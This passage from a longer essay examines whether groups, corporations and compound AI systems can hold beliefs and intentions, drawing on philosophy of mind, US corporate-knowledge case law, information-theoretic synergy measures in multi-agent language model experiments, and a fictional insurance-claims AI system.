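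Searle would say there is no collective intention here. He may well be right about what it takes for people to act together, because the freelancers don't seem to be doing so. List and Pettit are asking instead what it takes for the business to be an agent. The strikers share an intention without forming a group agent, and the business may be an agent even though its members share no intention. The two accounts conflict only if someone says that the business itself literally intends to keep its warehouse full. Searle's claim that all intentions are in individual heads rules this out, but that claim is part of his general view that mental states come from brains, so it isn't independent evidence that the business has no intentions.

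### The intentional stance

Dennett proposed deciding such cases by asking how best to predict what something will do. Moen explains in *Redundant Group Agency* that there are three strategies for this, which Dennett calls stances. From the physical stance, someone predicts that a keyboard's L key will stop working because water has gotten into it. From the design stance, someone predicts that pressing the key will put an L on the screen because that is what the key is for.

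Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent. A person playing chess against a computer can't work out its next move from its circuits, but can predict it by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and asking what a good player would do. Dennett holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system, and that there is no further question of whether it really has beliefs and desires.

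This seems to count too many things as agents. Dennett applies the strategy to plants that "want" to blossom in spring, and someone could apply it to a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warm. His partial defense is that the stance is justified only when it gives predictive power that no other strategy can. Anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict its behavior from its design, so attributing wants to it adds no predictive power.

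But this defense makes agency depend on the observer's abilities. An observer with enough knowledge of physics and enough computing power might predict a board meeting from the nerve cells of the people in the room. The existence of such an observer would not stop the board or its members from being agents.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) avoids this problem by treating successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as its definition. List compares it to a driving license, which is good evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. A system is an agent if it has the required states and acts on them, regardless of who observes it.

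List also explains that an intention controls an action when the agent would not have performed the action without the intention, and would still have performed it in other, similar circumstances if it had the intention. His example is raising an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. The same test could apply to a company that builds a factory after its board adopts a plan. If the company would not have built the factory without the plan, and would have built it even with a different contractor or site manager, then the plan explains the factory better than the instructions given on any one day.

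List's main argument that group agents are real is that the best theories in the social sciences require them. Economists explain what companies do by treating them as profit-seeking agents, and scholars of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in the Cold War. List says that if we can't explain a group's behavior without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one, just as we have reason to believe in gravity because it is indispensable to physics.

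Spiegel replies that talk of group agents is only a convenient abbreviation. The laws of heat are simpler than an account of every particle in a gas, but physicists can derive them from the behavior of the particles. Better research, perhaps aided by AI, might likewise let us explain groups entirely through individuals.

The comparison with heat doesn't clearly support Spiegel. A gas has a temperature even though that temperature depends on its particles. A complete explanation of a company in terms of its employees could likewise explain how the company comes to have aims, rather than show that it has none. But Spiegel is right to demand examples. List's argument applies only to groups whose behavior we can't explain as well without attributing aims to them, and someone has to show this for each group.

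Moen argues that predictions based on group agency often fail because members have reasons to vote dishonestly. Pettit's employees can illustrate the problem. Employee A believes that the danger is serious but wants above all to keep the raise. If the group votes on each issue separately, A can save the raise by voting that the danger is not serious. The group then rejects the claim that the danger is serious by two votes to one, and keeps the raise. Its minutes record a belief that the danger is not serious, although two of the three employees think it is.

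Suppose an inspector then offers a free safety check. Anyone who treats the group as an agent with the recorded belief would expect it to decline. But A might well vote to accept, since the check would not reduce pay. To predict the decision, an observer has to know what A believes and cares about. This matters for List and Pettit because they require an agent's beliefs to fit the facts as far as possible, not just one another.

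Moen concludes that treating groups as agents is reliable only under ideal circumstances. He has shown that a rule for combining votes does not by itself make a group an agent, because the members also need reasons to vote honestly. How often they lack such reasons is an empirical question, and probably differs between a small committee with one contested issue and a large company whose staff mostly follow standing policies. List allows for disagreement and power struggles among members, as long as treating the group as an agent still explains its overall behavior.

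### Adding up what employees know

Courts have had to decide what companies know and intend, because many crimes require a certain state of mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a conviction in which the jury had been allowed to add together what different employees knew.

American banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller at the same branch two to four checks at once. Each check was for less than $10,000, but the teller always gave him a single sum of more than $10,000. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A trial jury convicted the bank on 31 counts of willfully failing to report.

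The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would allow a jury to convict a company just for having poor internal communications.

The appeals court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary." It reasoned that large companies divide duties into small parts, so the people handling one part may not know what the others are doing. If knowledge counted only when one person had all of it, a company could escape responsibility because of how it had divided the work.

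The jury instruction makes the case look like a clearer example of pooled knowledge than it is. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable and had learned this from Patricia Murphy, the head teller. Branch managers and head tellers had also received instructions in a May 1983 memo to add up same-day transactions. So at least two employees may have known everything the bank needed to know. The court approved the rule for combining employees' knowledge, but the jury could have reached its verdict without it.

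Even where the rule is needed, it gives companies knowledge only in an unusual sense. Suppose A knows that the bank must report large withdrawals, B knows that several checks cashed together count as one withdrawal, and C knows that McDonough has just cashed three. If they never talk, nothing in the bank connects these facts, and the bank can't use them to decide that a report is due. Hutchins's navigators also had only some of the information each, but they combined it on a chart and steered by the result. The court could reasonably hold the bank responsible for failing to connect what its employees knew, but that doesn't show that the bank understood its obligation.

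People can be tempted to make such attributions because they want to hold someone responsible. List describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was careless throughout, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed appropriate. He thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have solved this problem. But he warns against inferring that something can be responsible just because it would be useful if it were. Having nobody to blame for a hurricane's damage, for example, doesn't make the hurricane an agent.

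### Why courts don't add up intent in the same way

The judge in the bank's trial treated willfulness differently from knowledge. The jury could find that the bank had acted willfully if a particular employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the bank itself had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. To judge whether it had shown such indifference, the jury was to consider how the bank informed its employees of the law, checked that they followed it, responded to warnings and carried out its own policies.

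There was evidence for both. Wong testified that Murphy had once chosen not to report a withdrawal because McDonough was "a good customer." Other employees suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker and was splitting up his checks to avoid the reports, yet the bank did not inquire. The jury convicted only the bank. It acquitted McDonough, and it acquitted Murphy and another head teller of personally helping the bank break the law.

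Later courts refused to infer a company's intent by combining the innocent mental states of its employees. In *Saba v. Air France* (1996), rain damaged a shipment of carpets after people handling the cargo broke several of the airline's own rules. An international treaty limited what the airline had to pay unless it had committed willful misconduct. The trial judge found that the separate failures together amounted to such misconduct, but the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this reasoning. It read the bank case as allowing a company's knowledge of facts to come from several people, while still requiring wrongful intent in particular employees for willfulness. That reading omits the part of the bank case's instruction about organizational indifference.

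The same court went further in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). The company had advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for reusing slightly radioactive material. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest but had business ties to firms with a stake in the outcome. The government accused it of knowingly making false claims for payment, and the trial judge allowed the jury to add up what its employees knew. The appeals court overturned the verdict on those claims. It held that a company should not be liable for fraud based on scraps of information held by employees who might not have known what the others were doing. The law already covered companies that deliberately avoided the truth or recklessly disregarded it.

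There is good reason to treat intent differently from knowledge. Facts that people know separately can together imply a further fact, even if nobody has drawn the conclusion, but separate intentions don't combine in this way. If one teller intends to finish work early, another to be polite to a customer and a third to save paper, these intentions don't add up to an intention to break the law, even if as a result nobody files the report.

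But these decisions reject only the method of constructing a company's intention by adding up unrelated mental states. They don't show that a company can't intend something that no employee intends. A policy that the company has adopted, that its employees follow and that continues after the people who wrote it have left is a different kind of evidence. The instruction about flagrant indifference comes closer to using such evidence, because it directed the jury to the bank's policies, training and response to warnings, although being indifferent to an obligation is different from planning to violate it.

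### Checks for a group's intention

Because an intention is a commitment, a judge can look for its effects in the group's behavior. Suppose that Pettit's employees have decided to give up their raise and protect themselves against electrocution. Three checks would help to show whether the group really intends this:

| Check | What the judge does | What the employees would do if the group intends it |
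|---|---|---|
| Stable aims | Waits, or looks at what happens when members change | Continue the project after C retires and a new employee takes over |
| Correction of inconsistency | Points out that two of the group's decisions conflict | Cancel a later decision to spend the same money on a party |
| Another route | Looks at what happens when the usual means fails | Find another electrician when the first goes out of business |

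A stable aim is weak evidence of a group intention by itself. A thermostat keeps the same target for years, and a company may repeat a policy in every annual report without acting on it. The aim has to affect what the group does, as List requires of an intention.

Correcting an inconsistency is better evidence, because it shows that the group's decisions constrain one another. A group that takes a majority vote on each issue can't guarantee consistency. Pettit favors a procedure in which the members learn that their votes conflict, discuss the problem and change some votes to make the group's position consistent. Members who do this clearly know what they are doing. A company could instead use a fixed rule, such as an accounting system that blocks any payment over the agreed budget. Then nobody needs to notice the conflict.

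The most informative test is whether a system looks for another route when its usual one fails, because this distinguishes commitment to a result from a habit of performing certain steps. A thermostat keeps sending the same signal when the heating fails. The bond market might by chance produce the same effect in several ways, but no part of it would choose one because it reduces the deficit. The mail-order business does better, because it replaces a supplier that fails and still aims for the same level of stock. But its flexibility is limited. If its warehouse burned down and its instructions didn't cover that, the freelancers might keep ordering goods to be sent there.

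These checks can also give a positive result when the intention belongs to a single person. A determined manager might keep a project alive, settle its conflicts and find new suppliers without anyone else caring whether it succeeds. The judge should therefore find out what happens when the manager leaves. If the project stops, the intention was probably the manager's. If the company appoints a successor, gives them the same task and pursues it by new means when necessary, the case that the company intended it is much stronger.

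## Measuring what the whole carries beyond its parts

At a bank like the one that served James McDonough, each employee could know one fact about a customer's withdrawals without anyone putting the facts together. Information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty, offers a way to measure the information that several components carry jointly but none carries alone. Some researchers have begun to apply it to groups of language models, and others have proposed a mathematical test for when such a group acts as a single agent.

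### Information that only the combination carries

The mutual information between two things is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. When a fair coin lands out of sight, there is one bit of uncertainty about the result. A witness who always reports the result correctly provides one bit of information, and one who guesses at random provides none.

Now take two fair random bits, A and B, and a circuit whose output is 1 when they differ:

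| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely, so the output is 1 half the time and has one bit of uncertainty. Learning that A is 0 rules out the last two rows, but the output is still as likely to be 0 as 1. The same is true if A is 1, or if only B is known. Each input alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the output, while the two together give 1 bit. That bit is synergy, or information that several components carry jointly and none carries alone.

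Many staircases have a circuit of this kind, with a switch at the top, another at the bottom, and a light that is on when the switches are in different positions. The circuit understands nothing, so synergy is not sufficient for understanding. Synergy among team members isn't necessary for good answers either, since one member who speaks Chinese could write all of them alone.

In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) proposed dividing the information that a set of sources provides about an outcome into separate amounts. With two sources there are four: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundancy), and what they provide only in combination (synergy). An older measure, interaction information, mixes redundancy with synergy and can be negative.

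The division is hard to calculate because it has four unknown amounts and only three equations. Suppose a circuit's output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Each input alone gives about 0.31 bits about the output, and together they give 0.81. If a definition of redundancy treats the two inputs as providing the same 0.31 bits, the synergy is 0.5 bits. If it holds that independent inputs can't share information, each provides its own 0.31 bits and the synergy is only 0.19. A figure for synergy therefore means little without the definition of redundancy used to calculate it. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that researchers have proposed many such definitions, and that some of the requirements behind them contradict one another.

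Riedl and Rosas want researchers to call a system's behavior emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They also describe some evidence, from Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, that synergy can matter for ability. That team measured synergy between pairs of attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate different pieces of a text. Synergy was highest in the model's middle layers, a pattern that was absent before training, and disabling the synergistic heads hurt performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. So although even a staircase light has synergy, a trained model may need it for some of what it does.

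### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy between whole models. Ten language model agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum of their guesses has to equal a hidden target. After each round, the agents are told only whether the sum was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many agents there are.

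The game is hard because agents that all reason alike get stuck. Suppose the target is 87 and each of ten agents starts in the middle of the range and keeps halving it. Ten guesses of 9 add up to 90, which is too high, and ten guesses of 8 add up to 80, which is too low, so the group can alternate between them forever. To reach 87 with these guesses, seven agents have to say 9 and three have to say 8, but nobody can tell them who should say which.

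Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the version dated April 14, 2025:

| Condition | What each agent received |
|---|---|
| Plain | The rules, and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range |
| Persona | The same, plus a character, such as Andrej, a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin |
| Theory of mind | The same as Persona, plus advice to consider what the others might guess and to complement them |

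The main formula compares the group with its members:

S = I(V<sub>t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>) − [I(X<sub>1,t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>) + … + I(X<sub>10,t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>)]

Here I stands for mutual information, and V<sub>t</sub> is the group's error in round t, the sum of the guesses minus the target. X<sub>1,t</sub> is the first agent's guess minus a tenth of the target, and so on up to the tenth agent. The score is the information the group's present error gives about its next error, minus the sum of the information each agent's present guess gives about it. A positive score indicates synergy. A negative score doesn't rule it out, because the formula subtracts information shared by several agents once for each of them. If ten identical agents each carried the same one bit about the next error, the score would be 1 − 10, or −9.

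A second test, applied to two agents at a time, measures the information about their next guesses that their current guesses provide together but neither provides alone.

Scores like these can be positive by chance, especially in short games, so Riedl compared them with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round. This leaves the group's total unchanged but destroys any lasting roles, such as an agent always guessing low. The other rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which disrupts how the agents' behavior develops together over time.

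On the main formula, about 3.5 percent of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that shuffled data would produce a score that high less than one time in twenty. Chance alone would put about 5 percent of groups below 0.05, so this count is no evidence of synergy. But a test combining all the groups' p-values was highly significant (p < 10<sup>−16</sup>). Riedl also removed time trends from the data and subtracted the typical shuffled score from each group's score. The corrected scores tended to be above zero in the Plain (p = 1.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>), Persona (p = 6.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>) and theory of mind (p = 0.02) conditions. The test on pairs gave clearer results for individual groups, with 37 percent of Plain groups, 44 percent of Persona groups and 18 percent of theory of mind groups below 0.05.

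The agents given the most advice about teamwork thus showed the weakest signs of synergy. But their groups were the only ones in which three agents' combined current guesses provided significant information about the group's next error (p = 3.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, compared with 0.974 for Plain and 0.846 for Persona). The third agent's guess added almost no information beyond the best pair's, so Riedl attributes the stability of these groups to alignment between agents, which is a form of redundancy. These agents also differed from one another more consistently than agents in the other conditions did.

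None of this made the theory of mind groups significantly more successful at the game. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl infers that a group needs both a shared aim and complementary roles. That is plausible, but it rests on one game and a statistical analysis that is difficult because groups that succeed quickly leave less data.

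The comparison between conditions also depends on how the data are analyzed. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and corrected for time trends, the test on pairs found synergy in the Plain and Persona groups but not in the theory of mind groups. When he instead compared the groups with simple artificial agents that only halved the range, only the theory of mind groups passed. The evidence that some synergy exists is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the three prompts. Some of the synergy may also come from the game, because the feedback each agent receives depends on the sum of all ten guesses.

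Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B solved 5.5 to 14 percent of their games, depending on the condition, while groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 solved 51 to 75 percent. The combined test on pairs was significant for all four models, but the test on the main formula was significant only for Llama 70B and Qwen3. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles about what the others were doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. All of these models are well behind the best current ones.

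Riedl warns against reading "sophisticated cognition or consciousness" into the results, since similar structures arise in simple systems such as models of contagion. He also did not try to show that a group does better than one agent. Some of the cleverness was clearly in the individual agents. For example, one theory of mind agent showed some grasp of the game on its own when it reasoned that if someone else picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely."

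### When one agent can stand in for many

Synergy shows that the parts of a group depend on one another, but not that the group is trying to achieve anything. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for that. Like Dennett, they regard a group as an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts its behavior, but they also require the predictions to hold when someone intervenes. Their method works roughly as follows:

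1. Describe each member's decisions and goals, and how the decisions affect the outcome. The authors use a causal game for this, a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs with arrows from causes to effects.
2. Write a simpler causal game in which one agent with one goal replaces the members.
3. Specify how to translate the members' actions into the single agent's actions, and changes to the members or their situation into changes in the simpler game.
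4. Make a change in the detailed game, such as a different payoff, and work out what happens. Then make the translated change in the simpler game.
5. Check whether the results agree for every change that the translation covers.

If they do, the simpler game is a causal abstraction of the detailed one, and treating the group as one agent loses nothing for these purposes.

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a learning system made of two programs, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only goal is accuracy. The actor chooses actions with the sole aim of getting a high prediction from the critic. Suppose the system controls a delivery robot that gets a reward for crossing a river. The bridge works 80 percent of the time and the ferry 30 percent, so an accurate critic predicts 0.8 and 0.3, and the actor chooses the bridge. If a flood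 cuts the bridge's chances to 10 percent, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches to the ferry. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices, and the researchers prove that the match is exact in their version of the system. The whole system therefore pursues a goal that neither program pursues, as long as the critic's predictions are accurate.

Sharing a goal, however, is not enough to make two agents a collective agent. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Once both have chosen 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, so describing the pair as one agent leaves out an outcome they can reach. The description becomes accurate if each agent chooses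 assuming that the other will respond in the best way. Whether the two form a collective agent therefore depends on how each reasons about the other.

Real groups will rarely match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close some simulated groups came. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. The citizens weighed the benefits of their own country's pollution against the harm from all five countries' pollution. The researchers made pollution less attractive to the citizens by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to translate these changes in 1,000 citizens into changes in five countries, each treated as one agent. On 500 new sets of changes, they compared the network's errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the outcome that would occur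 if nothing had been changed.

| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the rule picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

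These percentages measure agency imperfectly. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the one-agent description is mathematically exact, so the missing 5 percent comes from the network's imperfect learning. The random dictator scores low even though the country acts on one person's coherent preferences each time, because the next draw may pick someone with different ones. The discursive dilemma illustrates that the same citizens can form a more or less unified agent depending on how they combine their votes, and the simulation at least puts a number on the difference. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments also remove the dishonest voting that worried Moen, though few real elections could include them.

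Under this definition, even a stone counts as an agent, because anything can be treated as having a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. Jørgensen and colleagues call such agency trivial. To be a non-trivial agent, a system must sometimes behave differently because its situation has changed. An actor and a critic that handle two probabilities can meet this requirement, but most people mean far more than that by having a mind.

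### How group size changes a preference

A group can also settle on something its members did not prefer, without any goal of its own. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) using the naming game, which researchers use to explore how conventions arise. Two agents meet at random, and each chooses one of the same two words. Both agents gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't, according to an earlier version of the paper (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). Each agent remembers only its last five meetings. Nobody told the agents they were in a group, according to Quadir's description of the study for City St George's, University of London.

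The researchers used four models (GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) and eleven word pairs with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". They compared the word that an agent with an empty memory tended to choose with the word that a whole population of such agents settled on. In 1,000 runs with 24 agents, they found three kinds of difference:

| Effect | Example | One agent alone | The group |
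|---|---|---|---|
| Magnifies a bias | Llama, "American" or "Mexican" | Leans toward "Mexican" | Settles on "Mexican" more often than the lean suggests |
| Creates a bias | GPT-4o, "White" or "African" | Neutral | Favors "African" |
| Reverses a bias | Llama, "straight" or "gay" | Prefers "straight" | Favors "gay" |

The reversal in Llama appeared only in groups of six or more. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences, but groups of QwQ and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

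Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9 percent of runs with 3 agents, 72.0 percent with 10, 98.1 percent with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. In a small group, one word can win because a few early meetings happen to favor it. These accidents cancel out in a large group, so even a weak pull toward one word eventually decides the outcome. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large groups of Llama agents, however, never fully agreed on "old" or "young".

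Neutral agents can form a biased group because they are neutral only at the start. An agent that has just had two mismatches and a match may lean toward one word, and a test with an empty memory doesn't reveal this. The researchers therefore made a table of how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible memory. Each meeting has four possible results, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024, or 1,365, possible memories of up to five meetings. In the large simulations, the agents looked up their probabilities in this table. The results agreed closely with those from running the models directly.

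Those simulated agents are much simpler than Block's conversation machine, yet together they developed preferences that none of them had at the start. A group can therefore acquire a new preference even though none of its members understands the words during the game. The new preference isn't a group intention, because the game rewards only matches between pairs and nothing in it steers the population toward agreement. If half the agents later switched words, nothing in the game would work specifically to restore the convention.

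Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" only for the difference between what agents prefer alone and what they settle on together, not for a conflict with human values. All the agents in a population came from the same model, and any agent could meet any other. Populations that mix models, or in which agents have regular partners, might behave differently. The effects of group size may also differ in other tasks. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents from newer models, including GPT-5 mini, on pairs of opinions. In larger groups, the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own bias toward one opinion tended to shrink.

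### The measures in Searle's room

Synergy would be easy to find in the Chinese room. Suppose the person outside makes a claim, which the operator records on his scratch paper, and then asks in Chinese either "Is that true?" or "Is that false?" Half the claims are true, and each question is equally likely. The answer is "yes" if the question matches the claim's actual truth or falsity, and "no" otherwise. The question and the truth of the claim each give 0 bits about the answer separately, but together they give 1 bit. The result is the same for the staircase light, although the room also has to find out whether the claim is true. The measurement would show that the answer depends on a combination, but not whether anything in the room understands the claim.

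The operator and the rule book would score zero on mutual information because they never change, and something that never changes can't reduce anyone's uncertainty about which answer comes next. Yet the rule book determines every answer, as a judge could show by swapping it for a different one. The score also depends on how the judge divides the room into components. Two sheets of notes have synergy if they determine an answer only together. That synergy disappears if the operator copies them onto one sheet, although the conversation stays the same.

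Causal abstraction would test whether the room has a goal. A judge could describe the room as a single agent that wants to give helpful answers, then change what counts as helpful and see whether the answers change accordingly. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' rules for deciding stay the same whatever changes around them. If Searle's rule book is fixed in this way, the room can't be such an agent, however good its Chinese is. If the operator's notes on earlier conversations change how he answers later ones, the judge might count the notes as part of the rule, in which case the rule isn't fixed and the proof doesn't apply. Passing the test would be evidence that the room has a goal, but it wouldn't show that the symbols mean anything to the room or that the room experiences anything.

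The naming game needs more than one room, so a judge could build a thousand copies, pair them at random and reward them for choosing the same Chinese word. The copies might all settle on a word that a single room rarely chooses, which the judge could not have discovered by talking to one room. But the judge would learn nothing about whether any room understood the word, since a thousand lookup tables with 1,365 entries each could settle on it too.

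## A worked judgement of a compound AI system

Suppose that an insurance company in an English-speaking country uses a compound AI system to decide household claims from customers who write in Chinese. The company, its customers and all its test results are fictional. Five components share the work, and each has access to only a fragment of it:

| Component | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
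| Coordinator, a language model | The claim file, with short notes from the other components | Requests, and new notes for the file |
| Translator, a language model | The customer's message in Chinese | An English form with the damage, cause, date and cost |
| Search tool | The policy number and the cause of the damage | The number of the relevant clause, with its conditions in code |
| Rule checker, an ordinary program | The form and the coded conditions | "Pay" or "refuse" |
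| Letter writer, a language model | The decision and the clause number | A letter in Chinese |

In late May a Mrs. Lin writes that the cabinet under her sink has smelled of damp since the Spring Festival, and that yesterday the bottom fell out. She doesn't mention a leak. The translator enters "slow leak, since February" on the form. The search tool finds clause 14, which excludes leaks that last more than thirty days, and the rule checker returns "refuse". The letter writer then sends Mrs. Lin a refusal.

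### Whether it understands a claim

The company has 1,000 old claims on which its experienced staff agreed, 600 to pay and 400 to refuse. The service decides 940 of them correctly. Chinese-speaking staff then reword the claims without changing any facts, and the service decides only 700 correctly, 100 more than it would by paying every claim.

The service's records show that in 250 of the 300 wrong decisions, the translator had put the wrong cause or date on the form. For example, when a customer wrote that the floor had been "drinking since New Year", the translator entered a spilled drink as the cause. With a stronger translator, the service decides 920 of the reworded claims correctly.

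The judge also removes each component in turn and runs the claims in their original wording:

| Change to the service | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 940 |
| No translator, so the coordinator reads the Chinese message | 900 |
| No search tool, so the service decides without the policy | 620 |
| No rule checker, so the coordinator applies the clause | 860 |
| No coordinator, so the other components run in a fixed order | 790 |
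| No letter writer | 940 |

Removing the search tool lowers the score the most, but only because no component can decide a claim without the policy. Removing the letter writer doesn't lower it, because the score counts only decisions. The coordinator can evidently read Chinese well, but in normal operation it never sees a Chinese message, so this ability doesn't explain the 940 correct decisions.

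The service might have learned which kinds of messages usually end in a refusal, without using the policy much. To check this, the judge rewrites clause 14 to cover leaks of any duration. The service then pays 185 of the 200 slow-leak claims it had refused. The decision therefore depends on the message and the policy in combination, which is a case of synergy.

The entries on the form also have some connection to real leaks. In 85 of 100 cases where a plumber's report contradicts an entry, the service corrects the entry and reconsiders the claim.

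By the functional standard, the service understands routine claims fairly well and unusually worded ones badly. The version with the stronger translator deserves a better verdict. In either version, the understanding belongs to the service as a whole. The translator may understand Mrs. Lin's message, but it is never given her policy, so it can't work out what the message means for her claim.

### Beliefs in the claim file

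If the service believes that Mrs. Lin's leak began in February, something has to preserve that belief from one step to the next. The coordinator model can't do it alone, because it handles many other customers and has information about her only when it reads her file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that the beliefs and desires of such systems are sentences in stored text.

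They call these systems language agents, meaning language models inside a larger program that lets them observe, remember and plan. Their main example is a group of characters, created in 2023, who live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character has a file that begins with its job, relationships and goals. The program adds the character's observations to the file as sentences. The model picks out the important ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day, and the program adds all of this to the file too. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident of the town, asked what they would like to do, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

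The model alone could have written a fluent invitation, but according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini it could not have formed memories or carried out a long-term plan. On one common theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The sentences in the file create such dispositions only because the program feeds them to the model and acts on its output, so the compound system holds the beliefs, not the model.

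The judge can test this on the claims service. If the judge changes "February" to "May" in Mrs. Lin's file, the service approves her claim, even though the models are unchanged. If the judge restores the file and replaces the coordinator with another company's model, the service refuses her claim again. The belief about her leak evidently depends on the file and not on any particular model.

But some of the service's beliefs are not in a file. Inferring a leak from a smell of damp relied on knowledge the translator had acquired in training. Being in a file also doesn't make a sentence a belief. If the service never consults an old note about Mrs. Lin's previous address, the note is no more a belief than a forgotten letter in a drawer.

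Someone who doubts that Otto's notebook is part of his memory may also say that the coordinator only consults files, as a clerk does. But a clerk who lost the files would still have beliefs about some of the customers, whereas the coordinator would have none. There is therefore less reason to treat the coordinator as the believer and the files as its tools.

### Whether it intends to refuse

The rule checker's output "refuse" is not yet an intention, because the program starts afresh with the next form. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, accepts that a calculator's goal belongs only to its user, but notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what the agent was trying to do.

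After each refusal, the coordinator adds a note to the claim file. Mrs. Lin's reads, "Refuse under clause 14. Reopen if a plumber dates the leak to the past thirty days." The judge takes 100 refused claims, creates three kinds of problems for each, and then repeats the test with the notes deleted:

| Problem | What the service does if it intends the refusal | With the note | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
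| The payments office asks for approval by mistake | Declines | 94 | 9 |
| The refusal letter comes back undelivered | Tries another address | 90 | 12 |
| A plumber dates the leak to last week | Reopens the claim | 88 | 15 |

Because of the note, the service sticks to its refusal when something would otherwise undo it, finds another route when the usual one fails, and can reconsider for the right reason. The results are nearly the same with a different coordinator model, so the commitment doesn't belong to one model. These are good grounds for saying that the service intends to refuse Mrs. Lin's claim.

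It doesn't follow that the service intends to save the company money. When the judge adds a note to every file that the company is making a loss, the service refuses no more claims than before. The managers may have written clause 14 to save money, but that would be their intention, not the service's.

A critic could say that the refusal of Mrs. Lin is also really theirs. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a similar objection to group agents by the philosopher Manuel Velasquez. He held that a company's actions always originate in its members, because only they have conscious minds in which intentions literally exist. On his view, a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. But no manager had heard of Mrs. Lin, so nobody at the company had intended to refuse her in particular. Velasquez would have to say that nobody intended the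 refusal, and that the service only behaves as if it did. This position is consistent, but it makes consciousness a condition of intending anything, and it predicts the same results in the judge's table.

### Whether it is conscious

These results don't show whether the service has experiences. Nearly all its refusal letters express regret, but the letter writer learned such phrases from letters that people wrote. Chalmers's argument about replacing a brain's cells doesn't help either, because the service doesn't copy the organization of anything known to be conscious. The judge has no good reason to think the service is conscious, but can't rule it out, because it could be conscious even if none of its components are.

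This verdict has some bearing on the others. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, most theories of belief and desire don't require consciousness, but a few do. On Schwitzgebel's theory, a belief consists partly of dispositions to have certain experiences, so a service without experiences would be at most a borderline believer. Another theory defines a desire as a disposition to feel pleasure when one seems to have gotten what one wants. If that is right and the service feels nothing, it has no desires. It could still stick to a refusal, but a supporter of this theory might hesitate to call that an intention.

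### How many agents there are

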